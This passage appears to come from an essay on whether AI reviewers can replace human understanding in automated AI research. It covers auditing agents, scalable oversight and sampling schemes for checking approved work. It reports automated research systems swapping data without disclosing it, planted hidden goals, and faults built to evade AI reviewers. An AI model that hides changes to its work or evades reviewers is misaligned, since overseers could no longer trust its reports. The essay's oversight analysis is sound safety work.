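AI reviewers have had some success. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three Anthropic agents that look for misalignment in other models. When researchers tested them on models with planted problems, the agents found a hidden goal and worrying behaviour. Anthropic has also used them to help audit models such as Claude 4. Mathematics offers stronger cases. Jack Clark quotes a startup whose system proved a conjecture on the third day of a run and then improved the result twice. The proof checker Lean accepted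 the original proof and the final version. One suggestion in the discussion of *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* is to use formal proof in parts of alignment research too, by writing an exact specification and letting agents search for code that provably meets it. A person would still have to understand the specification.

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people supervise systems more capable than they are, for instance by having one AI system criticise another's output. Bodkin and colleagues find progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier company using such methods in production. They also think the volume of AI work will overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece of it is too difficult for an expert to understand.

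Others would do without human inspection altogether. According to Bodkin and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for fully automating AI research without it, and a startup called Recursive pursues self-improvement with automated reviews that look for cheating. Both acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make this safe. The automated research systems that Luo and colleagues tested in 2025 sometimes swapped the data without disclosing it, which is one reason for caution.

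The comparison with compilers fails because a compiler has an exactly defined job, which is to produce machine code that does what the source code specifies, and the programmer understands the source code. An agent may start from an instruction as loose as "make the model better at programming". It can add a reward for shorter reasoning without violating that instruction, so someone who never looks at the result doesn't know what they have approved. The comparison is right that people don't need to read every line, and a comprehension audit allows for this, since an engineer can explain how a program behaves and where it fails without having done so. The dispute is about whether people can stop understanding the design as well.

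*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can independently see what happens in it. A person who relies on an AI reviewer's report sees only what the reviewer detected and reported. The company would need good evidence that the reviewer is reliable before relying on its report.

Planted faults could provide some of that evidence if they included faults that a stronger model had designed to evade the reviewer. But people can plant only faults that they or their tools have thought of, so experts would also have to examine a random sample of the work that AI reviewers had approved. If they found no serious fault in a sample of 459 contributions, the same sampling formula would let them be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of approved contributions contained a serious fault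 they could recognise. They would have to repeat this for new generations of agents, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

Human understanding should be tested the same way, since nobody has shown that teams that pass a comprehension audit approve fewer dangerous changes. A fair trial would give the same faulty contributions to AI reviewers alone, to teams that had passed an audit, and to both together. If the AI reviewers did as well alone as with the teams, even on faulty contributions from a stronger model, it would be hard to justify requiring human understanding for that kind of work.

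All of this evidence has to come from people who can recognise a fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that using AI systems may undermine the expertise needed to oversee them. Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight until a strong safety case shows that AI development can do without it. If a company lets its staff's understanding lapse before then, it may have nobody left who can judge whether the AI reviewers are good enough.
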